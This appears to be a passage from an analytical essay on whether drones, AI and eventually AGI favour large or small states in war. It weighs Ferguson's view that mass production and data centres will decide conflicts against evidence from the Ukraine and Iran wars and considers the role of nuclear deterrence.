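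The war in Ukraine also provides some evidence about nuclear deterrence. Ukraine's long-range drones can strike up to 1,000 miles away and have damaged Russia's oil industry. Vladimir Putin has made nuclear threats but has not used nuclear weapons. This supports the view that a nuclear power will not use its weapons over every loss, even on its own territory. But Ukraine is trying to stop an invasion, and Russia's leaders would have much more reason to use nuclear weapons against an enemy that was trying to disarm Russia or overthrow its government.

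### Whether AI favours large states or small ones

Some observers conclude from the Iran war that drones help weaker countries resist stronger ones. Iran held out against the United States, and Ukraine has stopped the army of a country with far more people and money. Drone designs, explosives and open AI models are already widely available, and drones are often much cheaper than the weapons they destroy. If this continues, AI could make it harder for any one state to dominate, even the state that built the best model.

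Ferguson calls that conclusion a "dangerous illusion". He expects drone warfare to develop as the internet did, with a few giants replacing many small companies. No human staff can direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, so he thinks states with large data centres, advanced AI and mass production will win. In his view, Russia and the United States did badly because their armed forces adapted too slowly, and a large state that adapted well would beat a small one.

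His account of the two wars is plausible but hard to test, because whenever a large state does badly, he can blame its institutions. A test would require a war in which a major power used modern drones and AI well against a smaller opponent that also had them. China might be the first to fight one, since it dominates drone manufacturing and its AI companies are close behind America's. But it has not fought a war since 1979, and Ferguson thinks it badly lacks battlefield data for training military AI. The two views may also describe different periods. Small states may gain first because large ones are slow to change, and the large states' resources may matter more later.

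Ferguson says military power will depend on drone production, AI, access to training data, and a state's ability to reorganise its forces around them. The first state to build AGI would start with an advantage in one of these, AI. AGI might also help it design better factories and make more use of limited data, though reorganising its forces could still meet the resistance Horowitz describes. Ferguson explicitly leaves nuclear weapons out of this list, so even if he is right that AI favours major powers, that would not mean one of them could defeat another.
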